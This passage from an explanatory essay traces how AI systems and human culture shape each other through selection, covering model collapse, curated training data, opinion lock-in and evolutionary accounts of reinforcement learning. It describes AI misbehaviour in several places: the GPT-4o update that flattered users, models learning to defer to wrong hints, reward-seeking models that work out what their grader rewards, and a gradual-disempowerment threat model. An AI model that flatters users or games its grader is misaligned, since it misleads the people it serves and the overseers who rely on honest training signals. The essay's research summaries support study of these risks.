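The AI in the model only changes how accurately people copy the best person. It makes no discoveries, and its effect stays fixed however much AI improves. AlphaGo, by contrast, gave players a performer to copy that was better than any human. In the model, that would raise z for everyone at once. If an AI raised z by two in every generation, the population of substitute users in the example would gain 3.2 per generation, even though the spread of their results had halved. That is slightly more than complement users gain without such an AI.

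## What happens when models are trained on the outputs people select

Zhong and colleagues model an AI that never changes, but developers keep training new models, partly on text and images that people made with earlier ones and chose to keep. Those choices affect the new models, though a model trained on an earlier model's output can lose variety even without selection.

### Why rare content disappears first

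Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 stories, has it write 1,000 new ones, trains the next model on only those, and so on. Suppose also that each model learns perfectly, so the chance that a story it writes has a particular plot equals that plot's share of its training data. A plot found in one of the 1,000 stories then has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next batch (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). If it doesn't appear, no later model will write it. For a plot found in ten of the stories, the chance of not appearing in the next batch is about one in 23,000.

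This process doesn't favour common plots. The rare plot's expected share stays the same because the batches that include it contain 1.6 copies on average, which offsets the batches that omit it. Biologists call this kind of random change drift. If the loop runs long enough, only one plot remains, and each plot's chance of being that one equals its share at the start.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes sampling error as one cause of model collapse. Early in collapse, models lose rare content. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The effect can be worse if a model is too simple to represent its training data or if training fails to find the best parameters.

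Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Later models produced more text that the first model would have given a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original passages in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

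The experiment probably overstates the effect of drift because the models wrote with beam search. This method looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it discards unusual wording in every round.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Older web text remains available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When each new batch of model-generated stories replaced the previous data, the models became worse at predicting original stories they had not seen. When the new stories were added to all the earlier data, the models stayed as good or improved. The larger amount of data didn't explain this, because models trained on equally large but fully synthetic collections still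 got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even when people didn't write it.

A simple linear model shows why adding new data to old, rather than replacing it, limits error. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the error after n rounds is n times the first round's. If data accumulate, the batch from round i is 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² as much error as the first. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the first round's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

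However, rare features can disappear even when average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, and the error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

Because researchers define collapse differently, they have often disagreed about whether it occurred. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The experimenters counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required the error to keep growing, cited the same result as evidence against collapse.

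The same difference explains much of the conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which argues that even a small fraction of synthetic data does lasting harm when datasets are very large. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its original value does not grow without limit, but the increase is lasting.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take in the simplest case, where each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. If there are roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, as they assume, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But having more data does little to protect the rarest content, because an item that appears once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round whether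 the collection contains a thousand items or a quadrillion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear, though they don't know how much or how quickly.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers now broadly agree that replacing all the original data with synthetic data is harmful and that enough real data can prevent runaway errors, but they still disagree about how much is enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites studies in which mixing in synthetic data was harmful, harmless, or even helpful. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept accumulating when only a tenth of each round's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied.

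The definition of model collapse is also unsettled. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed only if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging collapse by the average over many imagined training histories, because a developer has only one. In the story example, the rare plot's average share never changes, but any single history eventually ends with only one plot. For the study of culture, the loss of rare content is the more useful measure, since a model can predict ordinary text well and still never write in a minority style.

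### Users' choices as a selection equation

People seldom keep everything a model makes. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of pictures users picked this way, and developers can train new models on it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what repeated rounds of such selection and training would do.

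In each round, the current model produces K outputs at random and a user picks one. The reward r(x) represents how much users like output x. The user picks x with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs. With two outputs whose rewards are 1 and 0, the user picks the one with reward 1 73% of the time. The next model learns to produce outputs in exactly the proportions users picked them.

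If x has share p(x) before the round, its share afterward is

p′(x) = p(x) × E[K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + S)],

where S is the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 outputs and E is the average over random draws of those outputs. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r across everything the model produces. K then cancels out, which leaves

p′(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r).

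Selection multiplies each output's share by e^r and divides it by the average of e^r, so the shares still add up to one. This is a selection equation in which e^r is fitness. The transmission term of the Price equation is zero because the new model copies the picks exactly.

Ideal training on human feedback has the same form, with the factor exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. After t rounds of picking and retraining, the total factor is exp(tr), the same as after one round of training on human feedback with β = 1/t. Users can therefore tune a model to their tastes by keeping the outputs they like, even if no developer asks them to rate anything.

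The Price equation also shows how fast this happens. If the trait z is fitness itself, the covariance of fitness with the trait is the variance of fitness, so

change in average fitness = (variance of fitness)/(average fitness).

The more outputs differ in how much people like them, the faster the average rises. Biologists know a version of this result as Fisher's fundamental theorem. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance divided by the highest fitness. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, because the variance in reward vanishes as average reward approaches the maximum.

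The outputs need not become identical. In the ideal case, those that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to each other. If users like oil paintings and watercolours equally, both survive. With finite data, though, drift could still eliminate one.

### A style that starts at 1%

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are in a style with a reward of 1, and all other outputs have a reward of 0. With many outputs to choose from, each round of selection and training multiplies the ratio of that style to everything else by e, or about 2.72. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so after five rounds it is e⁵/99 ≈ 1.5, and the style makes up about 60% of outputs.

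| Round | Picks only, large K | Picks only, K = 4 | Half picks (large K), half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 92% | 17% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 23% |

When users choose among many outputs (large K), average fitness rises by 0.03 in the first round, when nearly all outputs are equally unpopular. It rises by 0.35 in the sixth, when the initially rare style and other styles are both common, and by 0.005 in the eleventh, when few outputs in other styles remain. The process is slower with four outputs per choice because users who would like the rare style often aren't offered it.

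In the last column, half of each round's training data is users' picks and half is reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop in which 1% of items have the style. The style's share of the model's output stops changing at about 23%. At that point, the style makes up about 44% of users' picks, and the average of 44% and 1% is about 23%, so the next model produces it equally often. The reference data keeps the style from taking over, but the style is still about 23 times as common in the model's output as in the reference data.

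Larger amounts of reference data work much better. If reference data makes up a tenth of the total, the style settles at 84%. If it makes up four-fifths, the style settles at 1.7%. The change is so large because a rare style can sustain itself through users' picks alone if

(1 − a) × e^r > 1,

where a is the reference data's share of the total. For a reward of 1, this happens whenever a is below 63%. At 50%, the style would settle near 21% even if the reference data contained almost none of it. Stronger preferences require more reference data, and for a reward of 2 the threshold is 86%.

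Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model stays close to the reference data if the outputs users pick make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs they choose from. With four outputs, that means less than a quarter. This is a sufficient condition, so models may also stay close with less reference data.

They also tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users kept 2,500. When the users preferred images that a classifier recognized as airplanes, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classes still grew more unequal, because the classifier recognized some more confidently than others. As with exaggeration and engagement, selecting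 for one trait also changed a correlated one. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### When two groups choose

Real users don't all like the same things. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) let two groups with different tastes take turns at random. One group makes a share q of the picks and the other makes the rest. In the large-K case,

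p′(x) = p(x) × [q e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) e^r₂(x)/Z₂],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards and Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂. They prove that this can preserve both groups' favourites with no reference data at all. If the groups' tastes are very different, each group's favourites end up with about the same share of outputs as the group's share of picks.

Several conditions have to hold. The two groups' favourites must not overlap, and the first model must already produce some of each. All other outputs must become less common in every round, so there can't be a compromise that both groups like fairly well. Each group must also like the other's favourites much less than its own, especially if one group makes few of the picks.

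An example with two styles shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a minority makes 30% of the picks and each group gives its own style a reward 1 higher than the other's. The minority's style then settles at 7% of outputs. It settles at 28% if the difference is 3, but vanishes if the difference is 1 and the minority makes only 25% of the picks. Members of the minority with only a mild preference often pick the majority's style because they see so much more of it.

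Falahati and colleagues show that, when groups' tastes differ greatly, the resulting mix of outputs is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. Each group's weight is its share of the picks, so people who never pick anything have no influence. Even then, outputs that are no group's favourite disappear.

The CIFAR-10 results support the general idea but not the exact prediction. With one preference, the effective number of image classes was 1.0. With two equally frequent preferences it was 3.0, and with five it was 5.4. But when one of two groups made 30% of the picks, the effective number was again 1.0. If that group's favourites had kept 30% of the outputs, as the theory predicts for very different tastes, the effective number would have been at least 1.8. A large minority may therefore need more protection than the theory suggests. A standard measure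 of image quality also improved with more preferences, but that measure worsens when classes are missing, so individual pictures may not have looked better.

In one experiment, Falahati and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds using two preferences for text length. The model's texts stayed more varied in length when the preferred lengths were further apart. Adding new texts to the earlier pool instead of replacing it may also have helped preserve this variety. The result is weak evidence about variety in style or ideas.

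A second experiment ran for 30 rounds with Qwen-2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other models took the place of users and picked outputs for helpfulness, for safety, or for each half the time. Mixed picks kept both qualities competitive, whereas picking for only one reduced the other. About 60% of two-word phrases in the model's output were distinct with mixed picks, compared with 47% to 49% with a single preference.

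Groups may also use different models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers models that train on one another's curated outputs. One group's picks can then change a model that another group uses, so giving each group its own model doesn't fully isolate it from the other groups' choices.

### How developers choose training data

No major developer trains a new general-purpose model only on its users' favourite outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, and that leading laboratories have large collections of text written before chatbots. Developers also license books and news archives, and all of this text can serve as reference data.

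The web may still contain enough human text for this purpose. By the earlier estimates, 10% to 33% of English pages are mainly machine text, so a random sample would be 67% to 90% human-written. That is above the 63% threshold for a reward of 1, but possibly below the 86% threshold for a reward of 2. The calculation treats all machine-written pages as curated output from one model, which exaggerates the risk, and all other pages as unaffected by AI, which understates it.

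Developers filter web data instead of sampling it at random. Removing spam and garbled text makes some forms of collapse less likely, but filtering is also a form of selection. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a set of images chosen by a program trained on people's ratings of AI-made pictures. The documentation for those ratings warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Filtering with one such program is closer to selection by one group than by two.

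Developers could raise the share of reference data by filtering out machine-made content, if they could identify it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) discusses watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as machine-made. Watermarks help only when the generator adds them and they survive editing. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that many proposed remedies assume developers control the whole loop, know which model produced the data, or have labels. Someone collecting pages from the open web often has none of these advantages.

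Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces the effect of popularity on training. If a post appears on a million pages, a developer may keep only one copy. But a million differently worded versions of the same idea may all remain, and AI makes rewording easy. Deduplication therefore limits exact copying more than it limits the spread of a style or an argument.

Developers also generate training data on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures of natural text with rephrased web pages and machine-written "textbooks". The developer's instructions determine much of the content of such generated text. The study covers a single round of training, so it can't show what would happen if each new model rewrote the data for the next. In mathematics and programming, developers can use automatic checks to select for correct answers and discard incorrect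 ones.

The curation equation fits post-training better than pretraining, because in post-training developers deliberately raise the probability of preferred outputs. Meta's ad-writing model, which learned from the ads that Facebook users clicked, is a commercial example. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits drift, much as reference data does, but the changes can still add up if developers start each round from the newly trained model. To predict how far a real model will drift, researchers would need to know how strong users' preferences are and how much of the training data is curated output. They would also have to allow for changes in those preferences, as Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) do in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.

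## How people's preferences and models' values change each other

In the curation equation, users' tastes stay the same however many pictures they see. But someone who reads polished machine prose every day may come to expect it and pick more of it. If developers train the next model on those picks, the model and its users change each other. This can affect the model's style and also its values, meaning the tendencies that appear in what it recommends, refuses and approves of.

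### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues let users' tastes change. Their model describes each output by a list of features, such as its subject or tone, and users' taste by a list w of weights on those features. An output's reward is the sum of its features times their weights. Picking and retraining work as in the curation equation, except that a factor τ, which measures how strongly users discriminate, multiplies the reward. Tastes then change too:

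new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × (average features of the new model's output)

If β is 0.1, tastes move a tenth of the way toward whatever the model now produces.

Suppose a model makes only oil paintings and watercolours, 60% of them oils, and users at first like both equally. Their first-round picks don't change the mix, but seeing more oils gives them a slight preference for oils. They then pick slightly more oils, the next model produces more of them, and the preference grows. With τ = 5, β = 0.1 and many outputs to choose from, oils make up 84% of the output after five rounds and 99.5% after eight. If watercolours had started at 60%, they would have become dominant instead.

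The table shows where the share of oils settles if part of each round's training data is reference data, half oils and half watercolours.

| Reference data | Oils start at 60% | Oils start at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Half | 73% | 27% |
| Three-quarters | 50% | 50% |

When reference data makes up half of the total, neither style disappears, but the one that started ahead stays ahead. The starting point stops mattering only when reference data exceeds about 71%.

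Wei and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Without reference data, an item wins permanently if users' tastes start close enough to it and it starts with a large enough share of the output, which is always more than three-quarters. With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same stable outcome. This proof always requires more than five-sixths reference data, and much more if users discriminate strongly. At τ = 5, the value in their main experiments, curated output would have to be less than a billionth of the training data. These are worst-case conditions, and both effects occur well outside them in the painting example.

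In the experiments, an image model was trained for 20 rounds on pictures chosen by simulated users. Airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% when users initially preferred them, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. When 90% of the training data was reference data, all ten classes stayed about equally common in both cases. But β was only 0.01, so more than four-fifths of the users' original taste remained after 20 rounds. Fixed tastes would have produced much the same result, as Ferbach and colleagues had already found. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that reference data protects variety than to the claim that changing tastes cause lock-in.

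The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four image classes, including frogs and trucks, above 8% of the output. They assumed that pictures of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as the cheapest ones. Evenly mixed reference data met the target when it made up four-fifths of the training data, but not when it made up half. Reference data weighted toward the four classes met it at one-third, and cost about a third less than the evenly mixed data that worked.

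### Writing assistants that take sides

Some experiments support the assumption that people move toward what a model produces. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned toward the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterward. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about other social issues. Most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias, and warning them about it did not reduce its influence. The suggestions also changed people's opinions more than simply reading similar content did.

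The experimenters chose the assistants' opinions and measured people's views soon afterward. The studies show that an assistant can shift opinions in the short term, but we can't infer from them how large β is over months of use, or whether people who use several assistants and talk to friends would change their views at all. They also tested only how models influence people, because no model learned from what the participants wrote.

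### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them. This could lead to lock-in, in which one set of ideas or values dominates and the process that made it dominant keeps it there.

In one mathematical model, n people and one AI estimate an unknown number. In every round, each of them makes a new, imprecise measurement, the AI learns what each person believes, and each person learns what the AI believes. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's stated confidence fully, and a lower weight means discounting it.

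Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent evidence. A person tells the AI what she has measured, the AI includes it in its answer, and she takes that answer as confirmation from someone else. Each trip around this loop multiplies the weight of the old evidence by nλ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of the old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing. With 100 people (n) and both weights (λ₁ and λ₂) at 0.2, the old evidence counts four times as much after each trip.

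Qiu and colleagues call this condition weak, because with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines opinions. If the AI treats the average user as one source, λ₁ is 1/n, and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1 however many users there are. People would then have to give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. The proof also shows that the group settles on a wrong value, but it doesn't give the size of the error. If people's early errors are independent, many of them cancel out and the final belief may be nearly right, but a mistake that most people share at the start is more dangerous.

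Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano different opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy read all 100 opinions and summarized them in the role of an expert, and the 100 copies revised their opinions in response. On all four topics, the opinions ended close together near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two opposing camps had merged after 200 rounds.

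These agents were all the same model and had no new evidence. When one model rewrites text repeatedly, its outputs tend to settle into certain patterns, so some of the convergence might have occurred even without an expert who learned from the group. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but people's beliefs might not respond to an AI in the same way.

### Changes in what people write to chatbots

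Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a separate website over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far toward the trunk one must go from two randomly chosen concepts to reach a branch that contains both. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

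Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts together fell in messages to both models. This is mixed evidence that using chatbots narrows what people write about.

For their second test, they looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions have absorbed recent human opinions and feed them back, diversity should start to fall faster at those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. They call this "sudden but sustained drops", but the test detects a change in the trend's slope, not an immediate fall in diversity.

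Changes in who was using the site could produce the same pattern. A new version may attract people with a particular task, or lead others to take their more varied work elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for the date, the language, how long each person had been using the site and a four-month gap in access to GPT-4. All six measures still showed less diversity after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

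Changes in tasks are harder to rule out, because the same person may use a better model for different things. New versions also differ from old ones in many ways besides the age of their training data. If a new version gives more uniform replies, people responding to them will mention fewer concepts, even if the version learned nothing from users and nobody's beliefs have changed. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the declines occur. A chatbot company could test the hypothesis much better by randomly giving some users a version trained on recent feedback and others one trained without it.

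Researchers have shown that assistants can shift people's opinions and that models learn from people's choices, but nobody has yet shown the two effects feeding into each other outside a simulation.

### Approval as a training signal

The clearest case of users' approval changing a widely used model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. That May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

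In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A user rating one answer may well enjoy being told she is right. The harm comes later, perhaps after she has acted on the advice, when nobody asks for a rating. As in *Moloch's Bargain*, training on an immediate choice can reward a trait that the same people might reject once they saw its consequences.

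OpenAI's account makes it likely that users' approval contributed to the flattery, but the company had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much was due to the ratings. Deliberate training had held flattery down, and further training in the update weakened that restraint by giving users' ratings more influence.

Users also influence which models companies keep. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company restored it for paying users within days. They were defending the ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update. Some campaigned again when OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and removed it.

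In evolutionary terms, the model's warmth helped it survive another six months. The protest suggests that some people had come to prefer that manner by using the model, as in Wei and colleagues' equation, but they may have liked warm conversation before they ever used a chatbot. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the same people's tastes repeatedly.

### Stories about AI in the training data

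Models also learn from what people write about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of it. Adding machine-written documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

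Post-training, in which developers teach a model good behaviour, weakened these effects but did not remove them, so bad examples still matter. Developers can also make use of these effects by adding documents that portray AI behaving as they want it to.

The experiment shows that the mix of training documents can change a model's behavior, but it does not show that popular fears about AI make commercial models worse. The researchers controlled how often their documents appeared, while in ordinary training data frightening stories are mixed with manuals, news and jokes about chatbots. Commercial models also go through far more post-training. If the effect holds for them, a story could influence models without persuading many people, as long as it appeared often enough in the training data. People's reactions to those models would then become part of the next training set.

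### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up another model's traits even from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that didn't fit a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Bad behaviour also spread this way.

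The two models began with the same parameters, so when the copy learns to reproduce the first model's outputs, its parameters shift in a similar direction and its other behaviour changes too, even though the numbers contain no hidden message. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. This limits how much it could affect culture at large, because text on the web comes from many models and from people. It matters more when a company uses one of its models to write training data for another built on the same base. Filtering that data for unwanted opinions would not be enough, because the data contains none. Wanted traits could spread the same way, so the effect may reinforce a company's value training as well as undermine it.

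According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits can also pass through a judge's scores. The student never copies the judge's text and only learns which of its own answers scored well. But the relation between the scores and the trait can change during training. In one experiment, the rewards pushed the student toward smaller numbers, from an average of 9.5 to between 3 and 6, where the scores were negatively related to the trait. A relation measured at the start of training may therefore poorly predict which traits a model ends up with.

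### Why some traits spread in reinforcement learning

Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes what this does to any trait of the answers:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω, which corresponds to fitness, is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Because ω averages exactly 1, we don't need to divide by mean fitness. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so the transmission term is zero for traits of this kind. Such a trait can spread just by being correlated with reward, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. Exaggeration, for example, can spread through its correlation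 with engagement.

They tested it on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right during training, then asked the model questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, ended up ignoring the wrong hints.

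The threshold exists because following hints helps only when they are right more often than guesses. With four options, a model that can't do the arithmetic guesses correctly 25% of the time. Following hints that are right half the time doubles its reward, while following hints that are right a quarter of the time gains nothing. Hint-following was therefore a useful shortcut during training, unlike the floppy ears of foxes bred for tameness, which were a harmless side effect. The example is still worrying because training that rewarded only correct answers led the model to defer to people who were wrong.

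The equation accounted for the changes with final errors below 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint. But the equation must hold whatever causes the changes, so the close fit mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. It can't forecast which traits will spread, because fitness changes as the model changes.

To identify the pressures behind such changes, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring how much different training pressures raise or lower a trait. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it.

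Suppose, for example, that each training step multiplies the odds of a rewarded habit by 1.01, and that reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than habits suited to a single task. If training runs for 1,000 steps on one task, both kinds of habit grow equally and reward-seeking stays rare. If the steps are spread evenly over ten tasks, each specialised habit is rewarded for only 100 steps and its odds grow 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking is rewarded in every task, so its odds grow about 21,000-fold and it overtakes the specialised habits. *Physics of RL* finds a similar result in a toy model, where reward-seeking prevails even when it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are varied enough.

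The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect when it repeated the test on Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.

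Starting points matter here too, as they did for the oil paintings. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which traits left by earlier training shape what reinforcement learning amplifies. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made small, gradual changes inside models, mostly to features connected with formatting. Adjusting those features directly, without the training, recovered about 80% of the improvement. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities and habits a model already has, which would make the text it learned from earlier more important.

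Small accidents can have large effects when nothing outside the feedback loop corrects them. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) had a small Qwen model score its own answers to questions about itself, then trained it on those scores. All 60 runs started from the same model, and all ended somewhat differently. The results included a blissful lover of the universe, a Party loyalist and a model that praised its own answers as perfect. Many claimed to have feelings, which the original model always denied, although some had simply begun answering yes to everything. Zhong calls it a toy project, and developers don't normally let a model choose its own reward without any criteria, but it shows how a judge and a writer can change together.

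### Training values on purpose

Developers can discourage an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. In the arithmetic experiment, that would mean penalising a model for changing its answer to match a wrong hint. Developers must first identify the trait and find a way to measure it, which OpenAI had not done for flattery before the GPT-4o update. The penalty also selects only against what the measure detects, so a subtler form of the trait could survive.

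Developers can also try to give good motives as high a fitness as bad ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that inoculation prompting can help. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so the reward doesn't favour dishonest models over honest ones.

Another approach is to reward good character directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and reported in 2026 that behaviour improved well beyond those situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and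 Jozdien suspect that their machine-written training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Such training adds developers' choices to the loop, alongside users' choices. Like reference data, it can pull each new model back toward a standard that doesn't change with users' tastes. But that standard is a set of values chosen by one company, and if hundreds of millions of people take advice from the model, their tastes may shift toward it too.

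## Whether culture would go on serving people

When harmful traits have spread so far, people have copied or rewarded them. Readers shared the angry posts, and users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. Some researchers worry about a later stage, in which machines do most of the producing and choosing. Their argument has five steps:

1. Until now, every cultural variant has needed human minds to carry it.
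2. Variants that ruined their carriers therefore tended to die out.
3. Machines can create, carry and select variants too.
4. Competition will lead people to hand over more of this work to machines.
5. Harm to people will then do less to stop a variant from spreading, so culture may cease to serve them.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, along with similar ones about the economy and the state. They think culture, the economy and the state have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because all three needed people to take part. They expect machines to outcompete people at nearly everything, including art and companionship, and decision-makers to face pressure to involve fewer people. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone wanting it.

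### How well dependence on people protected them

Suppose a habit is so catchy that its carriers pass it on 20% more often than carriers of rival habits do. It also makes them ill or poor, which cuts their ability to pass anything on by 30%. If a rival leaves one copy per round, the harmful habit leaves 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and dies out. Now suppose that machines, which don't fall ill, make a share m of the copies. The habit's fitness becomes

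w = 1.2 × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − m)),

which is above 1 once m exceeds 44%. The habit then spreads, although it harms people as much as before.

Even without machines, this protection has often failed. *Gene and Meme*, by the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024), describes research by Hofhuis and Boudry on the European witch hunts, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. In the German city of Trier, the trials were slow and expensive, the persecutors did not profit from them, and accounts from the time describe misery on all sides. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that these beliefs about witches spread without substantially benefiting anyone.

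Harm lowers a variant's fitness only if it comes before the carrier has passed the variant on. If a belief spreads within a week and ruins lives ten years later, the harm barely reduces its fitness. So the second step is true of culture that quickly destroys its carriers, but much less true of culture that makes them miserable.

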